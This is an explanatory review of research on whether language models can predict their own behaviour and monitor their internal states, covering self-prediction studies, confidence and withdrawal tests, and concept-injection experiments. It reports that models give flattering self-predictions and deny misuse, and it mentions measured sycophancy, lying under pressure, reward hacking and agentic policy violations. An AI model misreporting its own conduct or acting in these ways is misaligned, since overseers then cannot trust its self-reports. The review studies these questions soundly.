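*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested how well models predict their own behaviour, using nine evaluations on topics such as sycophancy, demographic bias and lying under pressure. In the sycophancy evaluation, for instance, the researchers measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user disagrees, separately for each school or university subject. The model then had to predict its own rates. The score is the correlation between the predicted and measured rates, so it shows whether the model can tell in which situations the behaviour is more common.

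The 12 models include Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each counted once with reasoning and once without. The table shows average correlations for different questions.

| What the answerer sees | The model about itself | The model about AI agents in general | Average of other models, each about itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| The exact test items | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

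When the models were given only a description, their predictions about themselves were almost useless. Seeing the exact items helped, but it helped just as much when the question was about "capable AI agents in general", so the models gained no measurable accuracy from being asked about themselves. The gap between 0.24 and 0.28 is too small to show that the general question is better.

The 0.35 in the last column is partly due to averaging, which tends to cancel out the errors of individual models. A fairer comparison uses one model's answers at a time. On average, these correlated only slightly better with the model's own behaviour (0.27) than with other models' behaviour (0.25).

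The same pattern held when Blandfort and Pawar showed a model a record of its own measured rates in other situations. Its predictions reached 0.19. The useful information was in the record, and Claude Sonnet 4 used it better, reaching 0.28 when given the same record and told which model it was about.

Scale didn't clearly help either. On the four evaluations that allowed a comparison, the frontier models' self-reports were only 0.02 better than the smaller models', with an interval from −0.12 to 0.17, so a modest improvement is still possible.

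### Behaviours on which models differ

If every model behaves the same way, a general answer will be right about each of them, and there is no self-knowledge left to detect. Blandfort and Pawar estimate how much of the variation in a behaviour is specific to a model as

1 − (r/c)²

Here r is the correlation between the model's rates and the average rates of the other models, and c is the highest correlation possible given measurement noise. If r is 0.8 and c is 0.9, the share is 21%. The measured share was about 4% for capability (how often the model answers correctly in each subject) and about 97% for breaking a company's policies while acting as an agent.

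The table gives the correlations when the models saw the exact items. Reward hacking means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored.

| Behaviour | Share specific to the model | About itself | About AI agents in general |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | low | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| Reward hacking | low | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| Sycophancy | medium | 0.37 | 0.43 |
| Lying under pressure | medium | 0.20 | 0.37 |
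| Misuse under pressure | medium | 0.06 | 0.43 |
| Demographic bias | high | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Policy violations, first test | high | 0.11 | −0.09 |
| Policy violations, second test | high | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| Harmful actions as an agent | not given | 0.18 | 0.27 |

The general question's higher average comes almost entirely from the row for misuse under pressure. Without that row, both columns average about 0.26. When asked about misuse by any named model, including themselves, models denied the behaviour almost every time, so their answers couldn't track differences between situations.

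On the two policy tests, where models differ most, asking about the model itself gave better predictions. This could reflect slight self-knowledge, but the correlations are low, and the models saw only the opening of each long task. When models saw the exact items, their self-predictions also added a little information beyond other models' average behaviour, mainly for demographic bias and sycophancy. Blandfort and Pawar caution that a model could add this information just by reading the items well. Their results therefore show that any self-knowledge was small, but can't rule it out.

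### The flattering shift

Asking a model about itself, rather than about AI agents in general, did consistently make its predictions more favorable. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models given only a description predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. When models had the exact items, the difference was 9 points. On capability, where a high rate is good, they predicted higher rates for themselves. Blandfort and Pawar added this analysis after seeing the test results, so it is more exploratory than their main comparisons.

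A general preference for whatever the model identifies with could contribute to this shift. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, found that GPT-4o paired positive words with ChatGPT when told it was ChatGPT, and with Gemini when told it was Gemini. Instructions to be neutral barely changed this. The researchers didn't test whether models predict their own behaviour accurately, so the connection is only a possibility.

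The flattering shift also makes the low correlations harder to interpret, because a model might have useful information and not report it. The correlation rose from 0.04 to 0.22 when Blandfort and Pawar asked which of two situations would produce more of a behaviour, so that the model didn't have to state a damaging rate. But the general question about AI assistants had also done better than direct self-report, with a correlation of 0.16, so much of the information the models didn't report may have been about AI assistants in general rather than about themselves.

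Training a model on a record of its own behaviour improved the kind of predictions it was trained to make, but it also changed the model's behaviour, so the predictions partly described how the model behaved before training. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) reports a more encouraging result for a narrower task, in which models learn to say how an answer would change if a cue were removed. The models' explanations tracked their new behaviour even though the training examples described their old behaviour.

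### When would a confession be informative?

When a model writes that a professor's opinion may have swayed its answer, the statement could come from self-monitoring, but it could also come from textbook knowledge of authority bias, general knowledge of AI assistants, or the mention of the professor in the prompt. If the model writes this in 80% of the cases where the opinion changed its answer and in 80% of those where it didn't, the statement doesn't indicate whether the opinion had an effect, however good the model's explanation is.

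A model's report that something influenced its answer is informative if the model gives such reports at different rates when the influence changed the answer and when it didn't. It is evidence of self-monitoring if the model distinguishes these cases better than another model given the same prompt and answer. Hint tests usually measure only how often models report an influence that changed the answer. When Blandfort and Pawar compared models with outside observers on the models' behaviour across many situations, the models had almost no advantage. Mayne and colleagues found some advantage when models explained individual answers, so these explanations are the more promising kind of self-report to test with influences that only sometimes change the answer.

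## Can models monitor their confidence and internal states?

A model may be able to judge whether its answer is right even when it can't identify what biased that answer. Researchers can test this by comparing the model's confidence with an answer key, but a model can also predict its errors from how hard the questions look. In other experiments, researchers ask models about their own activations, which don't appear in the prompt.

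### Accuracy, calibration and ranking

Suppose a model answers five questions and states its confidence in each answer. It gives 90%, 80% and 60% to the three answers it gets right, and 70% and 50% to the two it gets wrong. Researchers can measure three things:

- **Accuracy** is the share of answers that are right, here 60%.
- **Calibration** is how well confidence matches accuracy. The model's average confidence is 70%, so it is overconfident by ten points.
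- **Ranking** is how reliably right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones. The usual measure, AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), takes every pair of one right and one wrong answer. It gives the share of pairs in which the right answer has the higher confidence, with ties counting as half.

Pairing each of the three right answers with each of the two wrong ones gives six pairs. The model gives the right answer higher confidence in five of them. In the sixth, it gives the right answer 60% and the wrong one 70%. Its AUROC is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

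Subtracting ten percentage points from every confidence rating would remove the average overconfidence and leave the AUROC at 0.83. If the model reported 60% every time, its average confidence would match its accuracy, but its AUROC would be 0.5 and its ratings wouldn't help anyone decide which answers to check. AUROC, which measures ranking, is therefore more relevant to self-monitoring than average overconfidence.

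A model can also rank its answers well while having a poor idea of its overall ability. Quick tests in *LLMs don't know who they are* (Variengien, 2026) suggest that current frontier models have this problem. For example, Claude Fable 5.2 and the weaker Claude Haiku 5.5 gave similar estimates of their own scores on an index of AI capabilities.

AUROC still depends partly on how hard the task is. Psychologists allow for this with the M-ratio, which divides how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones by how well the test-taker does the task. A ratio of 1 means the confidence reflects all the information behind the answers. The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) describes models' ability to rank their answers as generally weak to moderate. It also cites evidence that long reasoning can improve a model's answers while making its judgement of them worse.

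### Would the model keep its answer?

Cacioli (2026), in *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, tested whether models can pick out their own errors by giving 20 models 524 questions in six tasks. One question asks whether 0.000999 or 0.00100 is larger. In five of the tasks, the model then decides whether to keep or withdraw its answer, and whether to bet that it is right. The main score is

Δ = P(withdraw | wrong) − P(withdraw | right)

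A model that withdraws 50% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones scores +40 points. A model that keeps every answer or withdraws every answer scores zero.

Eight models averaged at least +15 points, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 highest at +39.4. Five others, including four versions of Gemini, kept nearly all their answers, right or wrong. DeepSeek-R1 withdrew at least 91% of its answers on each task, including four tasks where all its answers were correct. On six questions designed to mislead, 17 of the 20 models got every answer wrong, and kept and bet on all of them.

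Cacioli reports that the models' ranking by accuracy was largely the reverse of their ranking by monitoring. But the paper also gives a correlation of 0.16 between accuracy and the average withdraw score, which means the two were nearly unrelated.

The scores of accurate models also depend on very few mistakes. Sonnet 4.6 got 86 of 88 questions (97.7%) right on a task about comparing quantities. Its score of +93.0 is what a model would get by withdrawing both wrong answers and six right ones. Without this task, Sonnet's average falls from 39.4 to 26.0. Claude Opus 4.6 made no mistakes on the task, so its score is undefined. The grouping of models is fragile too, since moving the cutoffs by five percentage points reclassifies nine or ten of the 20.

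In the sixth task, the model chooses a strategy before it answers. It can answer directly for full credit, take a hint for half credit, or decline for a quarter. Sonnet 4.6 answered directly 98.6% of the time, and Cacioli concludes that it monitors its answers but doesn't use that monitoring to regulate its approach. However, under these rules a model should answer directly whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right. Sonnet earned 91% of the available credit, so answering directly almost every time was probably a good strategy.

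### Questions that look hard to anyone

A hypothetical model answers ten questions about capital cities and ten about obscure treaties, and gets nine of the capitals and four of the treaties right. If it reports 90% confidence on every capital and 40% on every treaty, it is perfectly calibrated and has an AUROC of 0.77. If it keeps its answers about capitals and withdraws those about treaties, its withdraw score is +55 points, higher than any model's average in Cacioli's battery.

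Yet this model has only sorted the questions by topic, which anyone reading them could do. A good score for confidence is therefore weak evidence of self-monitoring unless researchers account for how hard the questions look, and Cacioli's withdraw score makes no such adjustment. (Asking a model about AI agents in general, as well as about itself, deals with the same problem in tests of self-prediction.)

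### Two games without self-reports

Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, adjusted for visible difficulty. The paper's Delegate Game adapts a method from research on animals, which can't describe their confidence but can opt out of a trial when they are unsure. In the game, a model either answers a question or passes it to a teammate, and tries to maximise the number the team gets right. The prompt shows how the teammate did on earlier questions.

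Ackerman had already given each model the same questions in an ordinary test, and checked whether it later delegated the ones it had got wrong. The analysis controlled for each question's topic, length, share of non-alphabetic characters and similar features. For some models, it also controlled for the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer.

After these adjustments, many models still delegated questions they had got wrong more often than questions they had got right, but the effect was small. The highest correlation for any model on any of the four question sets was 0.3, where 1 would be perfect. Correctness is a rough measure of a model's confidence, because a model can be confident but wrong. When Ackerman instead measured confidence by how evenly a model had spread its probabilities over the answer options, the highest correlation was nearly 0.5.

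Models often misread the visible signs of difficulty. For example, several delegated questions with numerical answers more often, even though they were better than average at those. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised its team's score above what the better player would have scored alone, by 5.4 points on science questions and 8.6 points on general facts.

These results are evidence of a weak internal signal of confidence, at least in models from 2024 and 2025. But the adjustment covers only the features Ackerman measured, and a question can look hard in other ways. Ackerman also acknowledges that training may have taught some models which kinds of question they are bad at.

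The Second Chance Game tests whether a model can anticipate its own answer. The model sees a question from the earlier test and learns that its answer was wrong, but not what the answer was. It then has to give a different one. Models also change their answers for no particular reason, so in a control version the prompt says that the earlier response "was lost in transmission" and asks the model to choose again. If a model changes a share b of its answers in the control and c in the game, its score is

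(c − b) / (1 − b)

With invented figures of 20% and 50%, the score would be 0.30 / 0.80 = 0.375.

Many models scored above zero, but a model could also raise its score by guessing, choosing implausible options or answering more erratically. Ackerman checked for all three, and only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini had results on both multiple-choice question sets that these behaviors could not explain. For instance, when these models changed an answer, they tended to pick the option that had been their second choice.

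Even the best models changed their answer in only about half the cases where they should have. A model that couldn't predict its earlier answer could still change it 75% of the time by choosing at random from the four options, well above the rate for any of these models. The models may have some ability to anticipate their own answers, but they don't use it well.

### Access to a state and thoughts about it

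Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that a test of introspection has to establish two things:

- **Privileged access:** the model's report draws on its internal states, not just on the input.
- **Second-order representation:** the report comes from a representation about another of the model's representations. "My answer was a guess" is about how the model produced an answer, while "the answer is Paris" is about the world.

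Privileged access isn't enough for self-monitoring, because everything a language model does depends on its activations. When a model judges that a film review is positive, it uses its activations, but nobody would say it is examining them. Singh and colleagues also imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size. This rule could detect real changes that don't appear in the prompt, without representing them as changes to the model's own states.

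By this standard, success in the Second Chance Game doesn't demonstrate introspection either. A model could compute the answer it would normally give and then avoid it without representing its own processing.

This definition is demanding. Singh and colleagues acknowledge another philosophical tradition, which holds that people learn about their own minds by the same kind of inference they use to understand others. A model could more easily meet a definition based on that view, but the researchers think a phrase such as "introspective awareness" suggests the more demanding one.

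### Predicting labels made from activations

Li Ji-An and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could report on their activations directly. Their experiment had three steps:

1. They recorded a model's activations as it read sentences such as "I told my baby I loved her when she cried".
2. They converted the activations for each sentence into one of two labels. In one version, they used a classifier trained to detect unethical actions. In another, they used a direction along which the activations varied a lot from sentence to sentence.
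3. They showed the model some sentences with their labels and asked it to predict the labels of new ones.

The models did better than chance, which Ji-An and colleagues took as evidence that models can monitor their own activations. But a model can learn that one label goes with unethical actions and then predict the label from the sentence alone.

Singh and colleagues tested this by shuffling the ethical labels before training the classifier. The new labels still came from the model's activations but no longer corresponded to anything obvious in the sentences. The accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B fell to nearly what they would have scored by always giving the more common label.

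For labels based on how the activations varied, simple classifiers matched or beat the models' predictions when trained on the same number of examples. The classifiers used only the input, represented by the numbers assigned to each word before the model processes it in context.

The classifiers show that a model could succeed without privileged access, but not that the models did so. The shuffled labels are also weaker evidence than they seem. According to Liu and colleagues' survey, Ji-An and colleagues found that models can report or control only a small part of the space of possible activations. An arbitrary direction could easily fall outside that part, so a model's failure to report it would be consistent with their account.

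Singh and colleagues made a similar criticism of an experiment by Noam Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues (2026), in which a prompt contradicts a fact the model has learned, for example by saying that the capital of France is Rome. The model has to predict which of three categories describes how strongly its activations represent each answer. Llama 3 70B got 46% right for the true answer and 54% for the false one. A classifier given only the words "France" and "Rome" got 50% and 55%. This comparison is less even, because the classifier had 450 examples before balancing and the model had 30.

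### Injecting a concept

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, which makes Claude, changed a model's activations instead of its prompt and asked the model whether it noticed anything. This avoided leaving visible clues in the prompt.

This requires a pattern of activations that represents a concept, such as bread. In Singh and colleagues' version of the method, the researchers record the model's activations h at the word "bread" and subtract μ, the average over many other concepts. They scale the result to a standard length to get v, and add it to the activations x at a chosen layer:

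x′ = x + αv

Here α sets the strength of the injection. In the prompt, the researchers tell the model that they can inject "thoughts" and will do so on some trials, and they ask it what it detects.

*Introspection or entropy?*, which re-examines the experiment in open models, reports that when a concept was injected into their activations at the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 reported the injection and named the right concept in about 20% of trials. Space Daily's *Researchers slipped a single word, 'bread', directly into an AI model's own* (2026) reports no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection, though with that many trials the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 4%.

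Naming the concept is limited evidence that a model has noticed an injection, because adding a pattern for bread makes the model more likely to write "bread" whether or not it has noticed anything unusual. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe an argument that reporting an injection is stronger evidence, because the pattern for bread has no direct connection to the idea of having been injected.

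However, an injection might also make a model more likely to answer "yes", and *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (2025) raises the possibility that this explains the results. Trials without an injection can't rule this out, because nothing disturbs the model in them. A better control would inject the concept and ask an unrelated question whose correct answer is no.

### The same concept without an injection

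Singh and colleagues pointed out another problem with Lindsey's design. The model's state is unusual on every trial with an injection and normal on every other trial, so a model that detects only that something is odd will do just as well as one that detects changes to its activations.

They added trials that leave the activations unchanged but begin the prompt by telling the model that it is obsessed with a concept such as sushi and must mention it in every response. The table shows how often three of the five models reported an injection when their only options were to say that there was one or that there wasn't.

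| Model | No manipulation | Concept injected | Concept pushed in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0% | 10.9% | 48.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.6% | 35.8% | 32.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0% | 0% | 3.8% |

Gemma reported an injection more than four times as often when the concept was only in the prompt as when it had actually been injected. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B reproduced Lindsey's basic result most clearly, but they also reported injections when the concept was only in the prompt. Qwen2.5-72B almost never reported anything.

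Models might choose "injection" for the obsessive prompt because it was the closest answer available, so Singh and colleagues also ran a version with "prompt manipulation" as a third option. The table shows Llama-3.1-70B's answers in percent for one of the two wordings.

| What happened | Answered "nothing" | Answered "injection" | Answered "prompt manipulation" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.1 | 11.7 | 22.3 |
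| Injection | 21.5 | 40.2 | 37.6 |
| Prompt manipulation | 55.0 | 17.3 | 27.7 |

The model said "injection" more often after a real injection (40.2%) than after a prompt manipulation (17.3%), but it also said "prompt manipulation" more often after a real injection. We would expect this if an injection makes the model's state more unusual than a prompt manipulation does, and the model can't tell the two causes apart. The results also varied greatly between concepts.

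Singh and colleagues conclude that success in Lindsey's experiment may reflect a general sensitivity to anything irregular, though they don't conclude that models can't introspect. A model might monitor its states without knowing where they came from, and a model that passed the three-option test could still be using a simple detector.

The failures are also strange, because the manipulation is in plain text and a model could identify it just by reading the prompt. A model that fails to do this may not have understood the task, in which case its answers are weak evidence about how it detects injections.

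Singh and colleagues also couldn't run the control on the versions of Claude that Lindsey tested, because outsiders can't change those models' activations. The best results for Llama-3.1-70B came from injections at layer 2 of its 80 layers. A change that early may resemble a change to the text itself, so the two may have been harder for the model to tell apart than they would be with a later injection.

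### Does the model know what was injected?

Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald (2026) argue that models can detect that something unusual has happened but can't reliably identify the injected concept, and often guess a common word instead. Singh and colleagues note that this differs from their own criticism, because Lederman and Mahowald accept that models detect injections, while Singh and colleagues ask what that detection consists of.

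A model that can't identify an injected concept may still be introspecting, just as people sometimes sense that something is wrong without knowing what it is. But the model may correctly report that a thought was injected and still misidentify the thought.

Some models have information about the content of injected concepts. Kulveit (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, injected nine concepts into a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters while it processed an earlier part of the conversation. Its replies denied the injection, but its activations contained clear signs of detection, which faded in the last layers. When the prompt included accurate information about how AI introspection works, sensitivity to injections rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false positives rose by only 0.6%.

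The same prompt increased the information that the model's answers gave about which concept had been injected, from 0.61 to 1.05 bits. Identifying one of nine equally likely concepts takes about 3.17 bits (log₂ 9), so the answers gave about a third of the information needed, roughly enough to narrow nine concepts down to four. Kulveit notes that generic noise can't explain this, because it would carry no information about the concept. But the injected pattern could have directly made the matching word more likely, as in the bread example.

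A reader of the post *skepticism about introspection in llms* describes a test that avoids this problem. The experimenter injects a concept into one of five sentences, and the model has to say which one. Making the model more likely to say a word such as "bread" wouldn't help it choose the right sentence. The reader reports that accuracy increases with model size and argues that success requires genuine access to internal states. Success would be good evidence of privileged access, but a detector of unusual activations could also find the right sentence.

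### Predicting one's own output

Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, present the main evidence that models know things about themselves that other models don't. Their benchmark, Introspect-Bench, tests whether a model can predict what it will do, rather than whether it can report on its activations. It has four tasks:

| Task | What the model has to do |
|---|---|
| Word prediction | Predict a particular word, from the first to the tenth, of its own response |
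| Ethical dilemmas | Predict without written reasoning what it would choose after reasoning |
| Prompt reconstruction | Work out which of five similar questions led to a given response of its own |
| Heads-Up | Write clues to a secret word that a fresh copy of itself can guess |

As a control, Naphade and colleagues had other models attempt the same predictions about each model. On average, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.02), though the researchers hadn't trained them to do so.

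The size of this advantage is hard to judge. The benchmark's main table has a row labelled "Self Introspection" with an average of 64.2%, and five of the ten models in the table average more. The main text doesn't explain how this row relates to the others. The Heads-Up task also provides little evidence, because nearly every model scored above 90%.

Naphade and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to predict what it would choose in ethical dilemmas after reasoning, and found that its predictions were closer to its reasoned choices than its immediate answers were. They interpret this as evidence that the model has access to its long-term behaviour. But asking a model what it would decide after careful thought may also lead it to consider the dilemma more carefully, which could explain the result.

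Naphade and colleagues also analyzed another model, Qwen3-32B. When it predicted the choice it would make after reasoning, it spread its attention more evenly across the text at one layer. Transferring this attention pattern to runs with immediate answers reproduced 23.9% of the shift in its preference. They suggest that the wider attention produces a broader analysis of the dilemma. If so, part of the improvement comes from thinking about the dilemma rather than from self-knowledge.

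Blandfort and Pawar found almost no such advantage when they asked models how often they behave in certain ways. Both results can be right, because in Introspect-Bench a model predicts its response to a particular prompt. The model can start computing that response while it reads the prompt, and may be able to use part of the result in its prediction. This would count as privileged access, but it wouldn't require the model to represent its own processing.

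### What happens inside a model that detects an injection?

Singh and colleagues want evidence about a model's internal mechanisms because behaviour alone can't show whether it has a second-order representation. They describe the work of Macar and colleagues, including Lindsey, as a first step.

Macar and colleagues found moderate detection rates and no false positives across a range of prompts. Detection was strongest when the model was acting in its trained assistant role, which suggests that the ability comes largely from post-training. They also report that no single linear confound can account for detection. This counts against the simplest alternative explanation, that every injection happens to push the model in a single direction that makes it more likely to answer "yes".

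Macar and colleagues instead describe a hierarchy in which components they call "evidence carriers" feed into later ones they call "gates". This is more elaborate than a rule that responds to activation size, but many detectors collect evidence and then make a decision, including those that detect things in the text. The results so far don't establish whether the model represents the evidence as being about itself.

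Singh and colleagues list findings that would make this more plausible. A component that represents "my processing is abnormal" should respond to different kinds of abnormality. The model should also use the information elsewhere, for example by expressing less confidence when its processing has been disturbed. If the component seems to respond to large activations, researchers should test it on large activations without an injection and on injections that don't change activation size.

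Singh and colleagues cite a study of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained to detect injections. The model caught 95.5% of them with no false positives, but the training may have created a mechanism for that task alone, so high detection rates don't settle whether models can monitor their internal states.

In *LLM Introspection*, Shiller (2026) reran a year of injection experiments on a wide range of models and called the results "fairly messy". Shiller found that other explanations could account for much of the apparent introspection, but that definitive conclusions aren't yet possible. The models most likely to introspect belong to the leading companies, and outside researchers can't run injection experiments on them. Shiller therefore thinks that researchers with access should have to show that their models differ from the open ones.
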